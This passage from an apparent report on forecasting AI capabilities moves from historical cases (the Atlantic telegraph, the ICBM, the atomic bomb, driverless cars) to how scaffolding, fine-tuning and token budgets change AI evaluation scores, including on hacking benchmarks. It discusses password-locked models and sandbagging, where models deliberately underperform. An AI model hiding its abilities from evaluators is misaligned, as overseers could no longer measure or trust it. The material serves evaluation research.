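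A working replacement came in 1866, a year after another cable had snapped with more than a thousand miles laid. The 1866 cable carried about eight words a minute, nearly 80 times the speed of the first. Grace attributes most of the eight-year gap to a lack of support, and thinks the promoter Cyrus Field may have brought the date forward by years. Field led all five attempts, invested his own money and kept founding companies after others had lost interest. If he had given up in 1859, the Atlantic telegraph would have stayed inferior for longer, for reasons unrelated to the technology.

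### Vannevar Bush and the long-range missile

The best-documented sceptic in this record is Vannevar Bush, who directed American military research during the Second World War. He doubted the successor to Germany's V-2, a rocket that carried about a tonne of explosive some 320 kilometres. The V-2 was inaccurate and very expensive, but nobody could intercept it, and American officers began to imagine a version with an atomic warhead and an intercontinental range.

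Gainor's doctoral dissertation, *United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile* (2011), traces Vannevar Bush's statements through the archives. In December 1945, Bush told a Senate committee that a 3,000-mile rocket was "impossible today and will be impossible for many years". In his 1949 book, *Modern Arms and Free Men*, he wrote that the V-2 had nearly reached the effective range of a single-stage rocket with chemical fuel. He accepted that multistage rockets could be built, but said they would "never stand the test of cost analysis". He also saw no sense in trusting scarce atomic bombs to a "highly complex and possibly erratic carrier".

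Unlike Bush, Harold Urey and Leo Szilard, who had both worked on the atomic bomb, spoke in favour of missiles with atomic warheads at the same Senate hearings. But most of the Air Force's advisers preferred other designs, and money was short. In May 1947 the service stopped work on its one long-range ballistic rocket, the MX-774, saying it did not expect tangible results for eight to ten years. Military scientists told the contractor that missiles with a range above 3,000 miles were at least 25 years away.

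The Soviet Union made the first successful test of an intercontinental missile in August 1957. The American Atlas, which inherited much of its design from the MX-774, first flew the same year and entered service in 1959. The forecast of eight to ten years was therefore about right, and the forecast of 25 years was badly wrong. Bush's "many years" came to just under twelve, so his 1945 testimony was more accurate than its reputation suggests. The 1949 claim that such missiles would never be worth their cost proved wrong.

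That claim failed because of advances in warheads rather than rocketry. The atomic bombs of the 1940s were heavy, so the missile had to be huge, and their blast was small enough that it also had to land close to its target. In November 1952 the United States exploded its first thermonuclear device, which had more than 800 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. It weighed 82 tons, but within months physicists were predicting a version that weighed less than a ton. In February 1954 a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann concluded that the warhead could weigh 1,500 pounds and that the missile could miss its target by two or three nautical miles, instead of having to land within 1,500 feet. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the programme, later estimated that a missile designed in 1951 would have weighed a million pounds. Atlas weighed about a quarter of that. The Air Force gave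 Atlas high priority in March 1954, sixteen months after the first thermonuclear test.

Historians disagree about how to judge the delay. Schwiebert (1964), in the Air Force history *USAF's Ballistic Missiles*, blames public complacency and a lack of vision among scientists, and says flatly that Bush and the other doubters were wrong. Gainor thinks the Air Force had good reasons to wait, and moved quickly once it could expect a light warhead. He has the better documents, including Soviet ones that became available after the Cold War, according to which the two countries' programmes started in the same year. He also quotes the historian Kenneth Werrell's point that the early missiles stayed weak because they could not get funding until they had proved their worth, which itself required funding. Gainor accepts that there is some truth in this.

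Gainor, though, is defending a decision about what to buy. A buyer who waits for a better warhead loses little, because he can start when it arrives, but someone who has to guard against the weapon needs to know whether there will be time to prepare once the obstacle is gone. In this case, about five years passed between the first thermonuclear test and the first intercontinental missile, because engineers still had to build a very large rocket. The interval could be much shorter when the missing part is something that people can copy or download.

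### How general the pattern is

In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) looked for patterns across many such cases for AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies partly for clues about AI. He reports that the first version of a new technology almost always has very low practical value. Besides the steamship and the telegraph, he cites the first laser, whose spot was too faint to photograph for publication, and the first apparatus for purifying penicillin, which made too little to save the first patient. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, took the shortest reasonable route and ended in a crash landing in Ireland.

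His explanation is that people racing to a milestone improve only what it requires. The aircraft of 1919 was a modified bomber whose bombs had been removed to extend its range. A practical machine is harder to build because it has to meet many requirements at once, and building one is easier after someone has learned from a bad one.

The second pattern is that these technologies then improve rapidly, partly because the first version leaves many easy improvements to make. For example, the highest achievable intensity of artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945. After the invention of the laser in 1960, that intensity doubled about every six months for more than 15 years, an increase of roughly a billionfold.

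Grace, who worked on the same group's data, gives different figures for light intensity. In her figures, it grew by about half a percent a year before the 1940s, doubling every 139 years, and then by an average of 90% a year for 65 years, doubling every 13 months. The two authors presumably averaged over different periods. Progress speeds up sharply in both accounts, but the change from ten years to six months is too sensitive to the choice of dates to apply to another technology.

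Progress does not always speed up. Korzekwa calls acceleration a less robust pattern than the first and gives the counterexample of computer hardware, which improved at a remarkably smooth rate even as the underlying technology changed several times.

He also says that he did not test the patterns statistically. Most of his cases came from public suggestions of sudden jumps in technology, and the group gave more attention to those with a clear measure of progress. He estimates a roughly 50% chance that at least one of his four patterns is mostly wrong (the other two concern faster progress before an advance and disagreement among experts). If the four were equally doubtful and independent, each would have about a 16% chance of being mostly wrong. The claim about poor first versions is probably less likely to be wrong than that, because he describes two of the other patterns as less robust.

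### How often progress jumps

Grace asked a narrower question: how often does a single event put a technology far ahead of its previous trend? Her group examined nearly forty trends, including building height and the temperature at which materials superconduct. They counted an event as a large jump if it clearly added more progress than another century on the old trend would have. Ten events qualified, and 32% of the trends contained at least one.

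That percentage is an upper bound, because the group chose many of the trends in the hope of finding jumps. On average a trend had a 0.1% chance of a large jump in any given year, but that figure includes long stretches in which nobody set a record. Among new records, 1.4% were large jumps, so a trend with twenty new records would have about a 25% chance of including one if the records were independent. Counting by record seems closer to AI, where new models arrive every few weeks, though these figures don't show whether AI trends are as jumpy as building heights.

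Some of the jumps came from steady progress that people were not measuring. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but their speed didn't count towards the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When aircraft reached that range in 1919, the crossing took about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the best liner. The intercontinental missile is a clearer case. A rocket that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at thousands of miles an hour to cover the distance, so the first one to cross an ocean was bound to break the speed record by a huge margin. Grace points out that someone who watched the separate trend in rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted this. An evaluator who counts only completed 32-step attacks misses progress in the same way.

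She also found that about 15 of the trends had a sharp, lasting change in their rate of growth, and that in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a sudden improvement is a reason to expect more fast progress, rather than a one-off followed by a return to the old rate.

### The atomic bomb as an exception

The first nuclear weapons were already far more powerful than earlier explosives. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had improved from half the power of TNT to about twice its power, weight for weight. The bombs of 1945 were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, and each of the two that the United States dropped on Japan destroyed much of a city.

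Korzekwa regards the atomic bomb as the clearest exception to his first pattern. He explains that the Manhattan Project had to produce a usable weapon quickly, in secret, and from extremely scarce materials, so its scientists solved many of the practical problems before they tested anything. He thinks that with more time and plenty of uranium, they would probably have first built a test device that was useless as a weapon.

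One can object that physics left them little choice. A nuclear explosion needs a critical mass of material, and fission releases roughly a million times as much energy per kilogram as a chemical reaction, so even a crude atomic bomb could have had an enormous yield. Both explanations may be partly right, since such a bomb could still have been too large to fit in an aircraft.

The more awkward objection is that anyone can make the atomic bomb an exception to the pattern or an ordinary instance of it by choosing the measure and the starting date. For its weight, the bomb was the largest jump in the history of explosives. But Grace reports that early nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than conventional explosives for the same effect, so on that measure there may have been no jump. As a warhead for a long-range missile, the bomb of 1945 was a poor early version that needed nearly a decade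 of further work. The same choice of measure and starting date is available for steam engines, guns and AI.

The choice of measure is less arbitrary in risk assessment, where what matters is how much harm the technology can do. By that measure the exception stands. Korzekwa also takes it as a warning about AI, because when a state puts billions of dollars into a project, the first version of an important new capability might already be good enough to pose a major global risk. Evaluators who expect a weak version first would not get one in that case.

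### Technologies that stayed poor

All the cases so far are famous because the technology eventually worked, and that biases the sample. If 100 new devices all perform badly at first and ten go on to succeed, a historian who studies only those ten will find that every one began badly. But a device that began badly had only a 10% chance of success, so a bad beginning is not a promising sign. Korzekwa's first pattern is about how often successful technologies started out weak, but a risk assessor needs to know how often weak technologies become strong. Nobody has a complete enough list of failures to calculate that.

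Missile development included several of those failures. Bush had high hopes for the ramjet, an engine that compresses air by its own forward motion, and American designers hoped to use it in the long-range Navaho missile. Gainor records that the ramjet fell short of those hopes and that Navaho never entered service. Nuclear propulsion did worse. The United States spent about a billion dollars on nuclear-powered aircraft between 1946 and 1961 and never flew one under nuclear power. In 1947, informed people considered all of these at least as promising as the ballistic rocket, and an observer who had learned never to dismiss a weak new technology would have backed them all.

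Other advances worked but led to no further progress for a very long time. Nobody built anything taller than the tallest pyramids for nearly four thousand years. In the First World War, the German army built a gun that could fire a shell 25 miles into the air, when the previous record that Grace knows of was about one mile. But the gun was inaccurate, wore out its barrels quickly and carried a small charge.

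A technology can also improve while a newer one threatens to replace it. Economists call this the sailing-ship effect, after the idea that shipbuilders made their best sailing ships in response to steam. The clippers of the 1850s were faster than any earlier sailing ships, and later builders added iron and steel hulls and gear that let a smaller crew handle a larger ship. How much of this was a response to steam is debatable. Clippers served highly profitable long routes where steamers could not yet compete, so their builders may have been competing with one another. Old methods can also stay in use long after a newer one has overtaken them. Cotton growers kept using other kinds of gin, the machine that removes seeds from cotton, for at least sixty years after Eli Whitney's gin of 1793.

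This effect matters for uplift because an improving AI model may add no more danger than before if people without it get better tools or defenders fix their software faster. The effect is less reassuring where the harm does not depend on beating a rival. A new ship had to be better than the old ones to win cargo, but a novice who could do nothing without a model gains from it even if experts are still far ahead.

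### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have been both a surprise success and a long disappointment. In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles over 142 miles of the Mojave Desert, with a million-dollar prize. None finished, and the one that got farthest, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after a little more than seven miles. In October 2005 DARPA ran the race again over 132 miles, and five vehicles finished. Stanford's came first in just under seven hours.

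Judging the field by the first desert race would have led to a forecast that was proved wrong within 19 months, but extrapolating from the second would have led people to expect driverless cars too soon. Google started its driverless car project in 2009, and its successor company, Waymo, opened a service without drivers to the general public in Phoenix in 2020, 15 years after the second race.

Waymo has since expanded to other American cities, including San Francisco and Los Angeles. More than 20 years after the first race, its cars still cannot go everywhere that human drivers can, but the company's own analyses have found that the cars have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

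A team could win the 2005 desert race by finishing once, on a course closed to other traffic, but a taxi service has to complete millions of trips with hardly any serious mistakes. Each rare situation that the car handles badly takes time to find and fix, and this work took up most of the 15 years.

How reassuring this is about a dangerous AI capability depends on whether the harm is more like the driverless race or the driverless taxi service. Someone who uses a model to attack computers can often fail many times and needs to succeed only once, which is more like the race. Running a whole criminal operation without supervision is more like the taxi service, as is a long laboratory procedure in which each mistake ruins the materials. People who cite driverless cars as proof that AI always takes longer than expected are generalising from a task with an unusually low tolerance for error.

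### How long the weak phase lasts

The cases give no usable average. The dates in the table are rough, and choosing a different starting point or definition of useful work can move several of them by decades.

| Technology | Early weak version | First useful work on a serious scale | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handgun | 1300s | 1500s | about 200 |
| Atlantic steamship | 1819 | 1840s for mail, 1880s for much of the cargo | 20 to 60 |
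| Atlantic telegraph | 1858 | 1866 | 8 |
| Long-range ballistic missile | 1944 | 1959 | 15 |
| Atomic bomb | none | 1945 | 0 |
| Laser | 1960 | 1961, in eye surgery | under 2 |
| Driverless car | 2004 | 2020 | 16 |

The more recent phases are shorter on the whole, possibly because technology now matures faster. But seven cases that people remember because they turned out well are not enough to establish that, and one of the recent ones, the driverless car, took about as long as the missile.

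The cases support the conclusion that a weak first version is poor evidence of how good a technology can become. Lardner and Bush both reasoned competently from real measurements, but both erred when they inferred what later machines could do from what existing ones could. Alexander Fleming made a similar mistake about his own discovery when he insisted that penicillin was suitable only for surface infections. A weak first version would have been equally poor evidence for an enthusiast who expected nuclear-powered aircraft to succeed.

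The better judges could explain what was holding the technology back. Brunel knew that the problem was coal and had an argument for why a larger ship would solve it. The telegraph committee knew why the cables had failed. Von Neumann's committee could say how much lighter the warhead would be and how that would affect the rest of the missile. When an AI model fails a test, an evaluator can likewise ask what stopped it and whether anyone is likely to remove that obstacle soon. The solution may come from another field, as it did for the missile, so identifying the obstacle is not enough to predict when it will be removed. None of these cases can justify a developer's assumption that a capability will stay weak for five years, or even for one. The scores of successive AI models are better evidence of how fast the capability is improving.

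## How tools, scaffolding and further training change the same model's score

Comparing successive models is only useful if evaluators know how much one model's score can change with its tools, scaffolding and further training. If new tools can double a score, an apparent advance between two models may only reflect different test setups. Since 2024, researchers have measured this variation by starting from one model and changing these factors.

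### From raw model to working agent

In March 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tested a series of agents (models working inside a scaffold) on 195 tasks. The tasks included repairing a faulty server, running a simple machine learning experiment and answering hard science questions using the web. METR chose tasks it expected to be moderately difficult for agents at the time, and most had nothing to do with dangerous capabilities.

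METR put different versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 into the same basic scaffold, which let the model run commands and short programs. The raw version, which had only learned to predict text, completed 5% of the tasks. The version OpenAI released in June 2023, after post-training, completed 30%. METR saw a gain of about the same size when it replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, with GPT-4 in its best scaffold.

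METR then tried to raise the 30% score by rewriting the prompts and adding tools for editing files, browsing the web and viewing images. It also trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight possible actions at each step. The score rose to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

A test of GPT-4 before post-training would have recorded one success in twenty tasks, and the same underlying model later completed six in twenty, so an early test can badly understate what a model will soon be able to do. But METR's own efforts to raise the score added little after OpenAI's. METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to raise a model's ability dramatically once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent.

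The second finding is weaker than it looks, because a gain that isn't statistically significant may still be real. METR gives each score a margin of error of six points. If those errors were independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points, and a 16-point gain would mean 50% more successes. METR could also fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public interface, and it left out several obvious techniques. It adds that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-4 mostly on ordinary work, so performance on dangerous tasks might be easier to improve.

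The 5% starting point may be too low, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tested six downloadable models as agents before post-training, and all six completed a non-trivial share of the tasks. These models are much newer than GPT-4, so their results can't show what GPT-4 would have scored, but they suggest that a raw model can complete some agentic tasks if evaluators prepare the test carefully.

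More scaffolding does not always help. METR also tried two popular public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct (a simple loop in which the model reasons, acts and looks at the result). Both did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model.

### Two hacking benchmarks

In early 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models, and concluded that the models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence "in their present states". GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on a group of tests that required it to exploit a buffer overflow, a type of memory error.

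Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought Meta had made the tests unrealistically hard. Meta's prompt gave the model a whole program and demanded a single answer, with no room to reason or try things out. Human researchers guess, test the guess and revise it, and Project Naptime let models do the same. The model could look up parts of the code, run its own scripts and watch the program in a debugger, and the system automatically checked whether an attempt had succeeded. With up to 16 steps per attempt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 on its first attempt and 1.00 with ten attempts.

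Repetition alone would not have achieved this. When Glazunov and Brand ran Meta's original prompt on GPT-4 Turbo 20 times and kept the best answers, the model scored only 0.20. Those answers were all partial solutions, and Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at around 0.5 however often they repeated the prompt.

In a second group of tests, the model had to make a program crash. Glazunov and Brand doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score on these, from 0.16 to 0.32, just by adding software that detects memory errors more reliably, so part of the low score came from faulty measurement. They also found that some tasks had an unintended easy solution. With that removed, and with 20 attempts in each case, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 with Meta's prompt and 0.55 with Naptime, a solid gain but much smaller than the famous one.

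Weaker models gained less from Naptime. After 20 tries at the buffer-overflow tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 with Meta's prompt and 0.21 with Naptime. It probably gained so little because it could not reliably use several tools in a row. But another small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was failing partly because of its prompt. Its score after 20 tries rose from 0.26 to 0.72 when the prompt included one more sentence telling it to find a flaw and exploit it.

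Glazunov and Brand cautioned that these tools still needed substantial progress before they could have a meaningful impact on security researchers' daily work. Later that year, Google's team used a successor system called Big Sleep to find a previously unreported flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Willison writes in *From Naptime to Big Sleep* that the system was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had scored 0.01 on the buffer-overflow tasks with Meta's prompt.

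The other well-known case is InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 capture-the-flag exercises at high-school level. Published scores rose from 29% to 72% and then to 95% during 2024. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) reported the 95% score in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* and took the rise as a sign that earlier studies had not drawn out models' full abilities.

The three scores are not comparable, though. The 29% came from Google's Gemini 1.0 on 81 of the tasks, and the 72% came from an agent called EnIGMA on all 100. Turtayev and colleagues got 95% using OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a second model, o1-preview, to make plans. They allowed five attempts per task and left out 15 tasks, most of which needed internet resources that were no longer available. If EnIGMA failed all 15, it solved 85% of the rest, and the choice of tasks accounts for more than half of the gap between 72% and 95%.

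A better comparison is within the study, where GPT-4o alone went from 30% to 83% with one attempt per task. The original scaffold had shown the model only its five most recent actions and cut off each result after 500 characters. Agents sometimes found the answer but ran out of turns before submitting it. Turtayev and colleagues gave the model its full history, longer results and more software, and had it write down its reasoning before each action. Ten attempts per task with the original scaffold had raised GPT-4o to only 50%.

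The researchers' best agent solved 81 of 85 tasks, and they then changed one part of it at a time. It solved only two fewer tasks when GPT-4o made the plans instead of o1-preview, so the stronger model contributed little. It solved three fewer without the extra software and eight fewer without a feature that made the model write its commands in a fixed format. A simple loop of reasoning and acting solved 71 tasks on a single attempt, while a more elaborate design that explored several lines of attack in parallel solved 62.

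Turtayev and colleagues also suspected that OpenAI's models had seen some of the answers in training, because one agent submitted the correct answer to a different task from the one it was working on. If so, the 83% score could overstate hacking skill. Having seen answers doesn't explain the rise from 30% well, because GPT-4o had the same training in both set-ups, although a better scaffold may also make it easier to submit a remembered answer.

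### Experiments with a known answer

In these studies, nobody knew the highest score the model could reach. When METR's improvements stalled at 38%, GPT-4 may have reached its limit, or METR may have run out of good ideas. Researchers can only tell which if they know in advance what the model can do, and one way to know is to hide one of its abilities on purpose.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. The model's score with the password showed how much there was to recover.

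Fine-tuning, which here meant further training on examples of the task, usually recovered the model's hidden performance. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good example was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, possibly because a one-letter answer carries less information and is easier to memorise. Training on one type of problem also recovered performance on others. When Greenblatt and colleagues had only poor examples but could recognise a good answer, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its better answers. This still recovered most of the ability, as long as the examples were not too poor.

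Simply imitating poor examples worked less well. If the examples were often wrong, the model stayed below its true level no matter how many it trained on. When the task was to explain a mistake in some code, the model stayed well below its true level even with good examples. Relying on examples is a problem for testing the most capable models, because people can't write good examples of work that is beyond them.

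*The Elicitation Game*, published in 2025, compared fine-tuning with methods that leave the model unchanged. It used ordinary password-locked models and a new kind with a more resistant lock. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds and did better than steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs. On coding tasks, prompting failed against the more resistant lock, and the paper reports that only fine-tuning on the task and training the model not to refuse requests succeeded. An evaluator who relied on prompting would therefore have underestimated the coding ability of the models with the more resistant lock.

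How easily a method recovers a locked ability also depends on how researchers locked it. In a comment on *The Elicitation Game*, a researcher from the earlier study wrote that the earlier maths model had resisted prompting with examples, unlike the ordinary locked models in the new paper. The researcher suggested that longer training was one reason.

Locks that researchers build into a model may also be easier to open than ones that arise naturally. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that success against an easy lock is evidence of a weak lock rather than a strong method, and proposes training models that resist both prompting and further training. Researchers must then check that the model still has the ability, because if training has destroyed it, every method will look ineffective. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that models that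 deliberately underperform, a behaviour called sandbagging, may be harder to unlock than password-locked ones.

When no model has yet shown the real capability, a positive control can use a locked model instead. The miss rate measured on it counts only failures to draw out what the model can do by itself. Greenblatt and colleagues note that fine-tuning does not help estimate what a model would gain from tools or scaffolding. No experiment of this kind would have shown how much GPT-4 Turbo could do with a debugger.

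### Whether better models depend less on scaffolding

Developers now train models to plan, use tools and recover from mistakes, abilities that early scaffolds had to supply, so scaffolding should matter less than it did in 2024. Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark that tests whether models can fix real software bugs.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared the strongest models in a minimal scaffold with the best agents built by outside developers. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, a new model in a minimal scaffold had not matched the best agent of the previous generation. The gap has since begun to narrow, but AISI could not tell whether scaffolds now matter less, the benchmark is nearly solved, or builders need more time to adapt their scaffolds to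 new models.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports a similar narrowing on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the benchmark. Scores for GPT-4o ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold, while those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged from 73.2% to 77.6%.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), the closest thing to a successor to its 2024 study, tested the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. Many people suspected that METR was underrating models by testing them in plainer scaffolds. METR measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a simple ReAct loop, then repeatedly resampled the results. Claude Code did better in 50.7% of the samples, so the two were practically tied. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's own scaffold in only 14.5% of samples, but this difference wasn't significant either.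 The products may have been at a disadvantage because their makers designed them to work alongside a person. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present.

In most comparisons of scaffolds, a higher score could reflect luck rather than a better scaffold, since ten runs of one unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified have differed by up to six points. To account for this, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, also reran each model with the same scaffold. They tested seven models with Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent (a minimal scaffold with a single tool). On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning one scaffold. On the easier tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 93.1% and 95.1% with all three scaffolds.

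Liu and Han also found exceptions. OpenCode trailed the other two by eight to nine points with one Qwen model, apparently because it did not let the model continue answers that hit a length limit. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. Tools can also raise a score without any gain in the model's skill. In early runs with web access, the Qwen and DeepSeek models downloaded the published fix in 71% of attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked internet access.

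Two other studies of coding agents found that the scaffold had little effect on success. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the choice of task explained 32% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, the choice among three models explained 2.7%, and the scaffold explained 0.3%. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that the same model's score differed by zero to eight points between scaffolds, but the amount of text processed per solved task differed by up to a factor of forty. The choice of scaffold can therefore change how many attempts an attacker can afford, even when it barely changes the score.

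Scaffolds affect scores differently on bug fixing, which developers have worked on for years, than on less familiar tasks. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten Qwen and DeepSeek models. On bug fixing, the OpenCode scaffold's advantage over the simpler mini-SWE-agent fell from about six points for the weakest Qwen model to under three for the strongest. The pattern reversed on ProgramBench, in which a model has to rebuild a whole program from scratch, and only the newest models consistently benefited from a more complex scaffold. Claude Code raised the strongest Qwen model's score by 9.5 points and the strongest DeepSeek model's by 7.6.

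Hu and colleagues' explanation is that a weak model can't manage a complex scaffold, while a strong one needs it only for work it hasn't already mastered. In one ProgramBench task, the Qwen model in the minimal scaffold ran the original program 133 times to study its behaviour, used up its budget and produced a copy that passed 25% of the tests. In a scaffold with better tools and specialised helpers, it ran the program 43 times and its copy passed 68%. Hu and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning, which may have made the scaffold matter more than it would in normal use.

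*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested models on GAIA, a set of general research tasks that involve browsing and reading files. Before collecting data, Starace predicted that the strongest models would depend least on their scaffold. On the harder tasks, the opposite held among Anthropic's models. The most capable, Opus 4.7, scored 56% in a simple loop and 84% in a scaffold with separate roles for planning, acting and reviewing.

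The 28-point gap leaves out runs that a software fault spoiled, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. Extended reasoning was off in this test too. The simple loop had different tools from the other two scaffolds. Those two shared a set of tools and helped Opus about equally, so much of the gap may have come from the tools. This matters less for assessing risk than for explaining the result, since an attacker can change the tools as easily as the plan. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a gap of only six points on the same tasks.

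Scaffolding that helps a weak model can lower a strong model's score. *MAPLE* (2026) gave a playbook of rules from past experience to models that operate a phone. The playbook improved the smaller models' scores but did little for the strongest models and sometimes lowered their scores, apparently because the rules stopped them from exploring when something unexpected appeared on the screen.

The 2026 studies suggest that the gap is shrinking for bug fixing, among scaffolds that already work reasonably well. They do not show that it is shrinking for every kind of task.

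### Poor baselines and competent ones

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the starting set-up. Large jumps in score mostly occur when the first set-up lacks something basic, and gains over a competent set-up are usually below ten points.

| Experiment | Model | First set-up | Second set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glazunov and Brand, buffer overflows | GPT-4 Turbo | One answer, no reasoning or tools | Tools and up to 16 steps | 5% to 71% |
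| Turtayev and colleagues, hacking exercises | GPT-4o | Short memory, results cut off | Full history, written reasoning | 30% to 83% |
| METR, mixed tasks | GPT-4 after post-training | Basic working scaffold | More tools, best of eight actions | 30% to 38% |
| Hu and colleagues, rebuilding programs | Qwen3.7-Max | Minimal working scaffold | Claude Code | 43% to 52% |
| Liu and Han, fixing bugs | Claude Opus 5.5 | Minimal working scaffold | Claude Code | 93% to 95% |

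One objection is that people apply the labels "poor" and "competent" only once they know how large the gain was. CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data, shows how hard it can be to tell beforehand which label fits. Its organisers at Princeton built a standard scaffold, CORE-Agent, to compare models on equal terms, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with it. In December 2025 an outside researcher, Nicholas Carlini, ran the same model in Claude Code, and it scored 78%. The score rose to 95% after the organisers corrected mistakes in the grading.

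METR had also switched Opus 4.5 to Claude Code but found no difference, presumably because METR's simple loop already suited the model and CORE-Agent did not. Neither CORE-Agent nor Claude Code was better for every Claude model. On the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, Opus 4.1 scored 51% with CORE-Agent and 42% with Claude Code, but Sonnet 4.5 scored 44% with CORE-Agent and 62% with Claude Code, and Sonnet 4 scored 33% and 47%. Spending more would not obviously have helped, because the run that scored 78% cost $87 and the ones that scored 42% cost more than $150.

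*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* offers two guesses about the cause. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped older models and hindered a better one. Research that Liu and Han cite fits the first guess: models fine-tuned on one scaffold lost up to 29 points when researchers moved them to another. If models often come to depend on a particular scaffold, one that worked adequately for a model may work poorly for its successor, and an evaluator who keeps it to make the comparison fair could miss a real advance.

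Scores have also differed widely between scaffolds that people were actively using. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that GPT-5 solved 46% of a small set of SWE-bench tasks in a scaffold made for software work and 12% in a general-purpose one. Even GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of 2026, lost more than a third of its ARC-AGI-3 score when the scaffold did not preserve its reasoning.

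An evaluator with a low score from a single scaffold can't assume that better tools would add only a few points. That assumption becomes reasonable when several good scaffolds, including the developer's own, give similar scores on the same tasks. Even then, most of the evidence for small gains comes from ordinary software work. METR warned in 2024 that there may be more room for improvement on dangerous tasks because developers have trained less for them, and this possibility remains largely untested.

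## How the spending limit on a test changes its result

An agent that is failing a task can nearly always try something else, such as rereading an error message, writing another script or starting again. On a hard task it might continue for days, so evaluators set a limit, usually on tokens, turns (steps the model takes), time or money. The limit keeps the test affordable and lets them compare models on equal terms. But they score a run that reaches the limit as a failure, just as they would if the model had nothing left to try.

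In an extreme case, Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave Qwen3-8B, a small downloadable model, the same 1,319 school maths problems with different limits on the length of its answers. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. Eight tokens is obviously too few for a maths problem, but an evaluator could have mistaken the 52% score at 256 tokens for mediocre ability, when the limit had cut off 59% of the model's answers.

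Tight spending limits used to matter less in hacking tests. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by AISI in March 2026, explains that older models lost track of what they had done or got stuck, so extra tokens mostly added to the cost of failed attempts. Working with Irregular, a security company, AISI found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget.

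### Larger budgets on seven benchmarks

AISI researchers then tested how far this holds outside hacking. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 models and seven benchmarks, though not every model was run on every benchmark. In the main experiment, the researchers ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, on five tests of mathematics, medicine, software work and expert knowledge. For hacking, they reused earlier AISI results from ten models on 71 capture-the-flag exercises and from five models on The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network.

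Each run had a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens in the main experiment, and up to 50 or 100 million in the hacking tests. When the record of a run passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the older part and continued. In the main experiment, the model could submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs, the system told the model whether each answer was right, and in the other half it confirmed only that it had saved the answer. A run ended when the model used up its tokens, kept submitting the same answer or, if it was getting feedback, succeeded. In the hacking tests, the system always told the model whether it had succeeded.

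The table compares the usual limit on each of the five main tests with the study's limit. Where published limits vary, the table lists the highest.

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
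| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is shaky, since it rests on 12 problems and has a margin of 11 points either way.

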